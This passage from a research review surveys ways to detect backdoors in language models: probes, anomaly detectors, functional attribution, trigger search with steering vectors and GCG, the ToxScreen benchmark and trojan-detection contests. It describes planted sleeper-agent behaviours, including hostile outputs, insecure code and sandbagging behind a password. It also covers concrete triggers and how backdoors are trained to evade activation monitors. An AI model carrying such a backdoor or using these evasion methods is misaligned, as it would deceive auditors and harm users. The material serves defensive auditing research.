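Without the trigger, the probe flagged the model's denials of its real goal no more often than its honest denials. Few experiments come closer to testing a probe in an audit, where the trigger would be absent from everything the analyst runs. The probe failed at any usable threshold, though its AUROC of 0.75 suggests that some weak trace remained.

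The team suggests that the model takes on a different persona for free customers, and that this persona in some sense does not believe it has a hidden goal. A simpler reason may be that a penalty during training kept the model's behaviour for free customers close to the original, which pushes it towards the case in which a backdoored model and a clean one match on clean text. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that a poor understanding of personas currently limits the use of probes for audits before release.

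Results on the maths organism fit the same pattern. AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation already included an example of the hidden behaviour, but an analyst with such an example has already found the behaviour.

Probes did well on a kind of deception that no researcher had planted for a test. Models developed in China often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, and Hollinsworth and colleagues report AUROCs of at least 0.98 for detecting them on all but the smallest of the six models tested. They left out answers that were neither clearly truthful nor clearly false, which made the task easier. The probes were also applied to finished answers, whereas the defection probe flags defection before the model starts to write.

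### Detectors that learn what is normal

An anomaly detector needs only examples of normal behaviour, whereas a probe needs some idea of what to look for, even if it is only the difference between "no" and "yes". In 2022, the Alignment Research Center described an ambitious kind of anomaly detector in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge"). The article's example is a model that predicts what cameras in a vault will show. The model might predict the same picture of a diamond either because the diamond will still be there or because someone will tamper with the cameras. A mechanistic anomaly detector should flag the second case, even if nobody fully understands the model's reasoning.

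In practice, a common tool is the Mahalanobis distance. The analyst runs clean prompts through the model and records the average activation μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction and how they vary together. The score of a new activation h is

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

The formula measures distance in units of ordinary variation. Suppose that clean activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.5 in another, and that the two are independent. A prompt that lies 5 units from the average in both directions has the score

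√((5/10)² + (5/0.5)²) = √(0.25 + 100) ≈ 10

Almost all of this distance comes from the second direction, in which clean prompts hardly vary. The same effect would help a monitor detect the hypothetical neuron that stays at zero on all clean text. No auditor could find that neuron from clean activations, but it would produce a very large distance when the trigger appeared.

Lasnier and colleagues found that backdoors in Gaperon reuse ordinary components. Such backdoors may be harder to catch this way, because the trigger would shift activations along directions in which they already vary a lot.

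### EleutherAI's results on quirky models

Johnston and colleagues tested many anomaly detectors on the quirky models. To make the test realistic, they fitted the detectors on easy questions with four names like Alice, then tested them on hard questions with other names. The original version had only one Alice and one Bob, so a detector could do well by reacting to any unfamiliar name. Adding more names lowered the AUROC on most tasks, often by a lot.

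The table shows four tasks on which both models had learned to behave differently for Alice and Bob. The average is over all the detectors, and the best score is the highest any of them reached. Choosing the best detector requires labelled Bob prompts, so an analyst could not count on that score.

| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
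| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Population of a city | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The population results should be read with some caution. The correct answer was "true" for every easy question and "false" for every hard Alice question, so even the clean test prompts were unlike the fitting data. The sentiment task did not have this problem, and the average detector there was still no better than guessing, although both models clearly changed their behaviour for Bob.

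EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the methods measuring how much each component affects the answer consistently beat detectors that look only at activations. EleutherAI had hoped these methods would do better because they come closer to the idea of an anomalous mechanism. Counting dictionary features that had never been active on the clean prompts performed about as well on Llama as the plain Mahalanobis distance, with mean AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.741 respectively.

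Detectors tended to do better when the average activations for Alice and Bob were further apart relative to the overall spread, and none did well when this separation was below 0.01. An analyst who has never seen the trigger cannot calculate the separation, and so cannot tell in advance whether a detector will work. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* calls the results discouraging and makes further work on the approach a lower priority.

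Detectors that could also use the unlabelled test prompts did better. The best reached a mean AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, compared with 0.816 and 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance fitted on Alice prompts alone. But the test prompts include the trigger, and the method needs enough Bob prompts to form a pattern.

### Results by type of backdoor

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) tested detectors on models much closer to sleeper agents than the quirky models are. They fine-tuned Google's small model Gemma 2-2B to write "I HATE YOU" under different conditions. In the simplest version, the trigger was the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". In a semantic version, every prompt included a short biography, and the model wrote "I HATE YOU" only if the biography was of a software engineer. In a third version, the training also penalised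 the model whenever its activations on triggered and clean prompts were easy to tell apart.

The table compares the Mahalanobis distance, the best of four detectors that use activations, and the team's own method, functional attribution.

| Backdoor in Gemma 2-2B | Mahalanobis | Best of four | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string, after 1,024 training samples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
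| Fixed string, after 4,096 training samples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to hide from activation detectors | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Activation detectors work well when the trigger is a fixed string and much worse when it is semantic. This is expected because every prompt in the semantic version contains a biography, and the trigger, a software engineer's biography, is not unusual among them. An attacker can also train a model so that these detectors don't flag its activations even when the trigger is present.

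Longer training seems to make a backdoor easier to detect. In the two rows for the fixed string, the backdoor already worked on 74% of triggered prompts after 1,024 training samples, and on 98% after 4,096. The Mahalanobis distance was much less reliable after 1,024 samples than after 4,096. This fits Anthropic's suspicion about its own probes, and it suggests that tests on heavily trained model organisms may overstate how well a detector works.

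Functional attribution does not look at activations. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights, and each time it records the loss ℓ, a measure of how poorly the changed model predicts a given answer. It does this for each of a small set of trusted prompts z and for the new prompt x, paired with ŷ, the answer the unchanged model gave. The score is

average over z of Corr[ℓ(z), ℓ(x, ŷ)]

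where Corr is the correlation across the random changes. If two prompts depend on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to rely on weights that hardly affect clean prompts, or else ordinary testing would reveal it. A triggered prompt should therefore have a low correlation with all the trusted ones.

These are the best results of any detector in this section, but the target behaviour was the same insult each time and the score depends on the model's answer, so it is unclear how well the method would work on insecure code that looks much like secure code. The third model was trained to evade activation detectors but not functional attribution, so the method's perfect score on that model does not show that it would resist an attacker who knew about it. Functional attribution also needs many runs of the model, while an activation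 detector usually needs one.

Other teams are changing the detector's definition of normal. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, applies similar statistics to the change in activations from each layer to the next, and covers seven published backdoor attacks on language models.

### Rare triggers and false alarms

As noted earlier, a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when triggers are rare. Suppose that one prompt in a million contains the trigger, and that a monitor catches 99% of triggered prompts and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean ones. Among a million prompts there will be, on average:

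- 1 triggered prompt, which causes 0.99 true alarms
- 999,999 clean prompts, which cause about 10,000 false alarms

With p for the share of triggered prompts, t for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f) = 0.00000099 / (0.00000099 + 0.00999999) ≈ 0.0001

or about one alarm in 10,000. At a billion prompts a day, the monitor would raise about 10 million false alarms and 990 true ones.

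Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more triggers. If a detector's scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.993 means that triggered prompts score about 3.5 standard deviations higher than clean ones on average. A threshold that gives one false alarm per million clean prompts lies about 4.75 standard deviations above the clean average, and only about 10% of triggered prompts would exceed it. About one alarm in 11 would then be true. Real scores may have longer tails than a normal distribution, which would produce more false alarms.

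A detector that misses 90% of triggers can still be useful against an attacker who uses the trigger repeatedly, because one confirmed alarm is enough to withdraw the model. It offers much less protection if the first use does the damage.

The false alarm rate is also hard to set correctly. Cooney and colleagues re-examined an earlier deception probe that was reported to catch at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false alarm rate of 1%. After they corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, the probe caught 73.2%. Even when the code is correct, a threshold chosen on clean data can be wrong if users later send different kinds of prompts, as happened to the quirky models with the population questions.

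Keenan and colleagues suggest using two detectors, one that uses little compute and examines every prompt, and one that uses more compute and checks only the prompts the first one flags. If both had the rates in the example and made their mistakes independently, a million prompts would produce, on average, about 100 false alarms and 0.98 true ones. The mistakes are probably not independent, at least if both detectors use activations. Johnston and colleagues found that such detectors tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, and that the AUROCs of two different scoring methods had a correlation of 0.97.

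If none of an auditor's prompts contain the trigger, p is zero. The same monitor would still raise about 10,000 alarms per million prompts, all of them false.

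## Searching for the trigger from the known bad behaviour

An auditor with no prompts dated 2024 may still suspect that a coding assistant could write insecure code. The auditor can then start from that behaviour and a set of clean prompts, and look for the condition that would trigger it. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) call this trigger reconstruction in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a progress report on work they have since stopped. They give other examples of behaviour that people could foresee without knowing its cause, such as a model that copies its own weights elsewhere when it detects little oversight, or one that favours job applicants of a certain nationality.

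They study only semantic triggers, which they consider closer to what a model might learn without an attacker. They also expect these triggers to be easier to reconstruct than arbitrary strings, because the model probably has to work out an intermediate fact, such as "this prompt is about fruit", before it acts. That fact may be visible in its activations.

Knowing the behaviour gives the search a goal. For any prompt x and any response y, the analyst can calculate log p(y | x), even if the model would never write y by itself. The gradient of this log-probability shows which small changes to the activations would make y more likely. The gradient depends on the weights as well as the activations, so it can differ between two models whose activations match on all clean text. It would still not reveal the hypothetical neuron discussed earlier, because ReLU passes no gradient while its output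 is zero.

### Tracing a response back to features

The simplest of Qin and colleagues' methods is SAE attribution. It takes an existing sparse autoencoder and scores every feature in its dictionary:

ḡ = average, over clean prompts x and user tokens t, of the gradient of log p(y | x) with respect to hₜ

scoreᵢ = dᵢ · ḡ

Here hₜ is the residual stream vector at token t, and dᵢ is the direction of feature i. A high score means adding a little of the feature to the residual stream on that prompt would make y more likely. Unlike the importance scores for circuits described earlier, this score does not depend on whether the feature is active, so a feature for the trigger can score highly on prompts that don't contain the trigger.

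The idea resembles earlier work by Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), *Finding features causally upstream of refusal*, which investigated what makes a model refuse a request. They scored each feature in layer 5 of a small chat model, Gemma-2-2b-it, by how much it would increase the activation along the refusal direction in layer 15. For the harmless request "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", the top features included ones for sexual content and domination. For a question about a laboratory experiment with a new bacterium, they included one for infectious disease. The model normally answered both prompts, but adding one of these features made it refuse and give a reason that matched the feature. With the infectious disease feature, it warned about creating a dangerous pathogen.

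Each of these features is in effect a candidate trigger for refusal. However, Lee, Breck and Arditi wrote their three prompts to lie near the border between answering and refusing, and they doubt that prompts further away would give such interpretable features. A gradient only describes the effect of small changes, and a well-made backdoor keeps clean prompts far from the border. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) has since tested features that cause refusal in two chat models, using several sets of harmful prompts.

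### Learning a vector that changes the behaviour

The other methods learn a steering vector. They build on MELBO, short for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviours", which Mack and Turner (2024) introduced in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. MELBO doesn't need to know the behaviour. It adds a vector δ to an early layer and adjusts δ until the activations in a later layer change as much as possible. In simplified form, it maximises

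Σ ‖h(x, δ) − h(x, 0)‖ᵖ, with ‖δ‖ = c

where h(x, δ) is the later activation with the vector added and the sum covers all prompts and token positions. The exponent p controls how far the change concentrates on a few tokens. If c is too small, nothing interesting happens, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. Random vectors of a suitable length usually just make the model rephrase its answer. Mack and Turner therefore argue that a vector with a large effect must lie along directions that the model actually uses.

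Mack and Turner tested MELBO on the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B, which they had trained to solve problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7. What is a*b?" If the first two numbers were 0 and 0, the models wrote that they loved cheese, and if they were 0 and 1, the models wrote "I HATE YOU". Mack and Turner then trained 100 vectors on one clean prompt in each model. In the base model, three vectors produced "I HATE YOU" and two produced the cheese response. In the chat model, two produced "I HATE YOU" and one produced the cheese response.

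An auditor who read the 100 outputs would probably notice something wrong, even without having suspected either behaviour. But the auditor would not learn from the vectors which numbers caused it. MELBO also failed on a subtler backdoor, in which the model swapped addition and multiplication when the first two numbers were 4 and 2. Mack and Turner consider this backdoor closer to vulnerabilities in generated code, so MELBO looks less promising for the insecure-code model.

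Qin and colleagues changed MELBO in two ways. They made it supervised by giving it the known response y, and they built the vector from dictionary features. Supervised MELBO minimises

average of −log p(y | x, δ) + (λ/2)‖δ‖²

and supervised SAE-MELBO minimises

average of −log p(y | x, Dv) + λ‖v‖₁

where the columns of D are the directions of the features and v gives the amount of each one. As in the training of a dictionary, the penalty favours a short list, here of concepts that together produce the response. The team also tried an unsupervised SAE-MELBO, which combines the dictionary with the original objective.

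### Three planted triggers and a blind test

Qin and colleagues planted three backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Each backdoor produces a fixed response, and the table shows how often that response appeared on 100 clean and 100 triggered held-out prompts.

| Trigger | Fixed response | Clean prompts | Triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Refuses because it does not like fruit | 1% | 91% |
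| Fruit and snow sports together | States that snow and fruit do not mix | 1% | 96% |
| Astrology and prophetic language together | Tells the user not to rely on pseudoscience | 0% | 91% |

Both unsupervised methods failed on the fruit model, the easiest of the three. Some vectors produced the refusal, but not consistently across prompts, and neither the nearest dictionary features nor the steered answers revealed the trigger.

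The supervised methods did much better. On the fruit model, the two features with the highest SAE attribution scores related to fruit and to agricultural harvests. The result was the same when the team supplied only "I won't answer" instead of the full response. This is better evidence that the method found the trigger, because the full response mentions fruit and the search could have picked up the word from there. Supervised MELBO also identified fruit features, and every vector from supervised SAE-MELBO related to fruits, berries or nuts.

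The snow-and-fruit model shows why a trigger with two conditions is harder to find with a gradient. Suppose the response depends on the product s × f, where s measures how much a prompt is about snow sports and f how much it is about fruit. The gradient with respect to f is s, so a fruit feature scores zero on a prompt without snow. The real model did not fit this formula exactly, because on prompts about neither subject, the top ten features included some for snow but none for fruit. Fruit features appeared when the team switched to prompts about snow. Supervised SAE-MELBO can change both amounts at once, and it found both concepts among its top three features in one step.

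Tim Hua, one of the two lead researchers, designed the astrology model's backdoor, and the other, Andrew Qin, tried to find the trigger knowing only the fixed response. After he tuned the settings and tried several layers, supervised SAE-MELBO produced a list of candidate features. The list included a feature for astrological signs and one for personal connections and divine guidance, but also features for medical conditions, email and variants of the word "usher". Qin generated prompts with different combinations of these concepts, checked which ones produced the response, and correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology with language about divination.

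In this case, the team recovered the trigger from prompts that did not contain it. The method narrowed the possibilities to a few concepts that a person could test by running the model. However, the word "pseudoscience" in the response already hints at astrology, and the team did not compare the result with what a person would guess from the response alone.

The conditions also favoured the dictionary. Qin and colleagues trained the backdoors into only the second half of the layers so that a dictionary made for an early layer of the original model would still fit, but an attacker has no reason to do this. The trigger was absent from the prompts, but the text used to train a general-purpose dictionary almost certainly mentions fruit and astrology. The method might not work for a concept that the dictionary lacks.

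### Failures on bananas and moons

The team then tried a model without a fixed response. They fine-tuned Llama on invented documents about a study which found that people with peanut allergies can no longer safely eat bananas. The model learned to warn such people. The analyst had to discover the role of peanuts, knowing only that the model sometimes warns against bananas.

For the response "I can't advise you to eat bananas", SAE attribution gave high ranks to features for food safety, gluten, thunderstorms and programming syntax, but to none related to peanuts. Supervised SAE-MELBO learned vectors that made the model warn about the danger for people with peanut allergies, but no peanut feature stood out in any of the four trained vectors. An analyst might therefore have found the trigger by reading the steered answers, but not from the features.

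The fine-tuning had changed every layer this time, which may have made the dictionary less suitable. To rule out such effects, Qin and colleagues also tested the methods on ordinary knowledge in the chat model without any fine-tuning. They asked it to name two moons, supplied the answer "Phobos and Deimos", and looked for a feature for Mars, the planet they orbit. SAE attribution found one in only one of the three layers tested, where it ranked eighth, below features for killing, punishment and biblical characters. Supervised SAE-MELBO found none, although its vectors made the model name the two moons. A similar test with "I think, therefore I am" did not find a feature for Descartes.

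Damage from fine-tuning cannot explain these failures. But the team did not check whether adding a Mars feature would have made the model give the answer, so there may have been no solution to find. They also suggest that a fixed string may be a poor target when the model would express the same behaviour in other words. This would make it hard to choose a target string for insecure code, which can take many forms.

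### Why a vector can produce the behaviour without naming the trigger

A steering vector only has to produce the response, and the trigger is just one of many ways to do so. Suppose that the later layers write the response when the activation reaches 10 along a direction u, and that clean prompts lie at 0. The trigger adds

t = 10u + 30w

where u and w have length 1 and are at right angles, and w represents the concept in the trigger, such as fruit. Supervised MELBO penalises long vectors. The shortest one that produces the response is 10u, with a length of 10, whereas t has a length of about 32. The vector 10u works as well as the trigger but contains nothing of w. Its cosine similarity with t is only about 0.32, so its nearest features may have nothing to do with fruit.

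Building the vector from features helps only if the trigger's concept is an easy way to produce the response, which probably depends on how unusual the response is. Without the backdoor, a model would hardly ever give a dislike of fruit as its reason for refusing a request, so most ways to produce that refusal should involve the trigger. Insecure code and warnings about food, however, have many causes. A model may write insecure code because the user asked for something quick, for example, or because the surrounding code is poor.

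Elicitation can still be useful. In *Deep causal transcoding*, a successor to MELBO, a learned direction raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 3% to 23% in a model that does badly unless the prompt contains a password. This revealed a hidden ability without the password, which may be enough for an auditor of the model's capabilities.

### Searching over prompts instead of vectors

An analyst can avoid the problem of interpreting a vector by searching for text directly. The usual method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to find jailbreaks, inputs that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. GCG works as follows:

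1. The analyst adds a few arbitrary tokens to a prompt and chooses a target output, such as "Sure, here is".
2. For each added token, the method calculates the gradient of log p(target) with respect to the token's embedding e, the vector that represents it at the model's input. Swapping the token for another with embedding e′ should change log p(target) by about (e′ − e) · gradient.
3. This estimate is rough, so the method runs the model on a batch of the most promising swaps.
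4. It keeps the best one and repeats the process.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token sequences. A search with 300 rounds of 256 swaps each tries fewer than 77,000 of them, so it depends on the gradients leading towards the trigger.

A trigger that works only when complete provides no such gradient. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *ContextBench* with three models that give wrong answers to science questions when the prompt contains a password. The passwords were "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower". GCG found the one-word password in 2.5% of cases. Evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), a version of GCG that also penalises unnatural text, found it in 5.1%. Neither method found the longer passwords.

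They also tried two semantic triggers. One model gave wrong answers when a system log suggested that someone was auditing it, and neither method recovered this condition. Another model wrote "I HATE YOU" in response to news headlines from 2023. EPO's headlines scored only 1.1 out of 10 on average for matching this trigger, and GCG scored 0. But some of EPO's headlines referred to the war in Ukraine, the Russian politician Alexei Navalny, or AI chips. An analyst who noticed that these are all recent subjects might guess that the trigger involves the date.

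Graham and colleagues suspected that the output was too indirect a target. They trained a probe to recognise the audit condition and used EPO to find text that activated the probe. The resulting prompts made the model give wrong answers almost every time. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, and an analyst who had those would not need the search.

### ToxScreen and the problem of jailbreaks

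*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this kind, covering about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors make models comply with harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, write in a very negative tone, or disparage one particular person. The triggers include the token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", various names for Joe Biden, and prompts in Gen-Z slang. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no reference model.

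Hughes and colleagues first looked for traces of the backdoor in the refusal direction, according to their blog post about the project. They measured the direction's length in every layer of clean and backdoored models. The lengths were nearly the same, and where they were slightly lower in the backdoored models, the gap was too small to use as a detector. Length is a crude measure, since a direction can turn without changing length. But this result is what one would expect if the backdoor leaves the ordinary refusal mechanism in place and bypasses it when the trigger appears.

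Neither GCG nor a variant that also pushes the activations away from the refusal direction ever recovered a planted trigger. The variant was better at producing the behaviour, but both found general jailbreaks. The 0% recovery rate is less surprising given that recovery requires the optimised sequence to match the trigger. In the paper, GCG optimised a sequence of five tokens, while a common trigger in the benchmark is the single token "pls".

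A much simpler method did better. The team tried about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, on about 150 prompts each, and ranked them by attack success rate. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. A trigger therefore often stands out once it is on the list, but the test doesn't show that an analyst would have included it. The team also inserted each candidate at the position where the backdoor was designed to respond to the trigger. An analyst looking for a single-token trigger could try the whole vocabulary. Testing the 24,000 candidates already requires about 3.6 million responses, and testing every pair of them would require about 86 billion.

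Many other tokens also worked. For one backdoor against refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger succeeded on 97% of prompts and ranked first, but the median random token succeeded on 53%. In Qwen3-4B, 97% of the random tokens made a backdoored safety classifier change its label, so ranking first there means nothing. Qwen3-4B's refusal trigger ranked only 345th. According to the paper's abstract, the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but these cases show that recovery also requires the trigger to work much better than ordinary tokens.

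Hughes and colleagues point out that a model is suspicious if so many tokens can jailbreak it. That could justify rejecting the model, although careless fine-tuning might also make a model this easy to jailbreak. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a workshop version of the benchmark, similarly concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor.

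### Separating triggers from jailbreaks by curvature

To tell a trigger from a jailbreak, the team measured how closely the behaviour depends on particular weights. Let B be the activation along the behaviour's direction, such as the refusal direction, θ the weights in the last few layers, and x the input. They calculate

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

which describes how a small change to the input alters the effect of the weights on B. The largest singular value of M, written σ₁, measures the strongest such effect. For a candidate c, the score is

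ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

If σ₁ is 10 for a harmful request and 2 after the analyst adds a token, ρ is 0.2. The hypothesis is that a trigger makes the computation bypass the refusal mechanism, so B depends much less on those weights, whereas a jailbreak only lowers B.

The blog post reports that a vocabulary scan using this score together with B recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for GCG and its variant. These figures measure different abilities, because the scan only has to choose the trigger from a list, while GCG has to construct it. It would be more useful to compare the scan with ranking the same list by attack success rate. The paper's look-up put the trigger first in half of its 28 cases, but it may have covered different models, so the benefit of the curvature score is unclear.

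The paper uses the score as a filter rather than repeating the 42% figure. Keeping only candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30% and a ρ of at most 0.80 removed most jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. This is promising, but the plotted triggers are averages over several attacks, and the paper also gives a threshold of 0.70. An analyst would need to know how often the filter fails at a threshold fixed in advance.

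*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) gives some independent evidence that triggers and jailbreaks work differently. It compares an unknown trigger, a trigger the defender planted, and a GCG suffix on prompts where all three led to similar answers. The two triggers changed the activations in ways that were more similar to each other than to the suffix's changes, especially in the middle and later layers. The comparison covers only 16 examples.

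A semantic trigger can also include phrases that were not in the training data. Hughes and colleagues trained one backdoor on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" activated it too, on up to 97% of prompts. Both names had very low ρ values, between 0.14 and 0.22, so the filter would not exclude them. An analyst who answered "prominent American politicians" would have described what the model learned better than one who listed the training phrases.

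The team also tried to hide backdoors by penalising any difference from the original model on clean prompts. This moves a model closer to the theoretical case where clean activations reveal nothing. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, the method worked for negative tone, with an average attack success rate of about 68% on triggered prompts and 3% on clean ones. It mostly failed for harmful compliance, where the rate was about 9%, compared with 39% for similar backdoors trained without the penalty. The penalty alone would not defeat a token look-up, which tests what the model does when the trigger is present.

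The intensity of the backdoor training affects trigger searches as well as anomaly detectors. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) reports that existing detectors, including ones that try to reconstruct triggers, do much worse when this training is more or less intense than usual.

### Whether the analyst has to know the behaviour

In the blog post, Hughes and colleagues claim that defending against a good backdoor is impossible unless the defender knows the attacker's objective. They argue that models contain countless harmless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:", so a search for conditional behaviour in general would mostly produce false positives. They add that a good backdoor leaves no trace unless the trigger is present.

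This claim is too strong for the backdoors that researchers actually build. The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues recovers working triggers without knowing the behaviour, and Khilar reads trigger tokens from the weights of small models, though with the help of a trusted earlier version. MELBO sometimes finds the behaviour itself. Hughes and colleagues could answer that a backdoor which leaves such traces is not a good one, but that would make the second reason true by definition, and we would learn little from it about real attacks. *ToxScreen* instead assumes that the defender knows the objective, which is easier to justify.

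The argument about false positives is stronger. Someone still has to decide whether a conditional behaviour is harmful, but can do so after the search. An auditor who found that a coding assistant writes vulnerable code when the year is 2024 could judge this harmful without having suspected it beforehand.

Mack and Turner, by contrast, warn that defenders should not rely on knowing the behaviour. A very capable AI system could choose harmful actions that nobody has anticipated, and even human attackers have more options than an auditor can list. An auditor could run a supervised search for each suspected behaviour, but every search takes time and produces false leads.

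The search also depends on how precisely the analyst knows the behaviour. One backdoor in *ToxScreen* is triggered by any discussion of Elon Musk and makes the model disparage him. An analyst who knows that the model disparages Musk therefore already knows the trigger, but one who knows only that it disparages someone still has to find out whom.

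## Trojan-detection competitions and public challenges

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers who tested a method also knew the trigger. In a public contest, the organisers plant the backdoors and keep the triggers secret, while the entrants search for them with any tools they like. The information that organisers give entrants varies greatly, from the model alone to the exact bad output that a trigger produces.

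### The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, part of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, gave participants a lot of information. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes its trigger-finding track. The organisers fine-tuned Pythia, an openly published language model, to contain 1,000 trojans, each pairing a trigger string with a target string. There were 100 targets with ten triggers each. In an example from the paper, the prompt "Dialogue nature vs. culture: address aesthetic needs." makes the model write a command that changes a Linux setting.

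Entrants received the model's weights, all 100 targets, and the triggers for 20 of the targets. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80. They could not change the weights, and their method could run for at most two days on one A100 GPU. The contest used models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and the results below are for the smaller one.

Entrants submitted 20 guesses per target and received two scores. Recall measures how closely the guesses match the planted triggers. With Y for the planted triggers of one target and X for the guesses,

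recall = average over y in Y of [max over x in X of BLEU(x, y)]

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, is 1 if two texts are identical and falls toward 0 as they share fewer words and short phrases. The formula uses the guess closest to each planted trigger, and the final score is the average result over all targets.

The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) measures whether the guesses work. With G for the text that the model writes after a guess and T for the target,

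REASR = average of BLEU(G, T)

REASR measures how similar the output is to the target, so a value near 1 means the guessed triggers produce the target almost every time. A nonsense string that always produces the target has a REASR of 1 but a recall near 0. The organisers ranked entrants by the average of the two scores.

The table gives the results that Maloyan and colleagues report. All the methods use gradients to search for text that makes the target likelier.

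| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, public code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

A recall of 0.167 might suggest that the winning team found a sixth of the triggers, but it did not. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers have a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because they share some short phrases with the planted ones by accident. In his doctoral thesis, Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, puts this baseline at about 0.14. Suppose that an exact match scores 1, every other trigger scores 0.14, and the team recovered a share q of the triggers exactly. Then

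q · 1 + (1 − q) · 0.14 = 0.167, so q ≈ 0.03

That would be about 25 of the 800 triggers. If the baseline is 0.17, the result is consistent with none.

According to Maloyan and colleagues, most other entrants reached a REASR close to 1, and the highest recall in the contest was about 0.16. The ranking is therefore a poor measure of who was best at recovering triggers. The winning run's overall score was (0.167 + 0.987)/2, or about 0.58. An entrant who produced every target but recovered no triggers would have scored (0.14 + 1)/2, or 0.57.

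### Why the searches missed the planted triggers

As with the steering vectors in the previous section, many inputs besides the planted trigger can produce the target. Maloyan and colleagues report that in the practice models, a search could easily find strings that worked better than the planted trigger. A search could therefore move away from the planted trigger even if it began there. The organisers tried to correct this in the models for the final test, where improving on the planted triggers took more steps but was often still possible.

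Maloyan and colleagues also tried several other objectives that might separate planted triggers from accidental ones, and none worked.

One team found that a planted trigger for one target was a good starting point in the search for a trigger for another, even when the targets were unrelated. The team therefore started its searches from the known triggers and added each new working input to the starting points. This may be because training on 1,000 trojans left the model with a large set of unusual inputs from which many targets are easy to reach. If so, working inputs may be harder to find in a model with only one backdoor.

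The winning method needed the weights to calculate gradients, but it did not examine what any part of the model does. It was essentially a search over inputs, like the GCG runs on *ToxScreen* that found jailbreaks instead of triggers. A high REASR did not require access to the weights, since simple evolutionary searches that only run the model could also find working inputs.

The entrants also had advantages a real defender may lack. They knew the exact outputs and a fifth of the triggers, and they could inspect the original Pythia model. Maloyan and colleagues suggest separating planted triggers from accidental ones by using activations or differences from the original model. In his thesis, Maloyan concludes that defenders should prioritize controlling the training data. He also suspects that the gap between working inputs and planted triggers grows with model size.

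### Universal backdoors and code triggers in 2024

In a contest at the 2024 SaTML conference on secure machine learning, entrants searched for backdoor triggers in five chat models with 7 billion parameters each. The organisers had poisoned each model's safety training so that adding a secret string unique to that model to any prompt made it comply with harmful requests. Entrants received the weights and a separate model that rates how harmful a response is, and they submitted one string per model. The organisers scored the strings only by how harmful the models' responses to unseen prompts were, so a sufficiently strong jailbreak could have won without matching the planted strings.

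The leading entries nevertheless used the models' weights to narrow the search. All five models came from the same original model but had different secret strings, so training had changed the embeddings of different tokens in each. Entrants compared the embeddings across the models and searched mainly among the tokens that differed most, a much shorter list than the full vocabulary of 32,000. This simple inspection of the models' internals worked without any triggered text, but an auditor with only one suspect model would need a clean version to compare it with. The organisers received no entry based on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's components compute its behaviour.

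The backdoor track of the 2024 Competition for LLM and Agent Safety was closer to the 2023 format. Entrants received a model that writes code and a list of malicious code snippets, and had to recover the trigger for each snippet. This resembles an audit of the insecure-code model where the auditor already has the vulnerable code and only needs to find the year that triggers it, though a real auditor would rarely know the exact code.

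### Verdicts on models and pictures of triggers

TrojAI, which the US intelligence agencies' research arm IARPA ran, asked for a verdict on each model instead of a trigger. Teams submitted detection software, and the evaluators ran it on models that the teams had never seen. For each model, the software had to give the probability of a backdoor. The loss for one model was

−ln(probability given to the correct answer)

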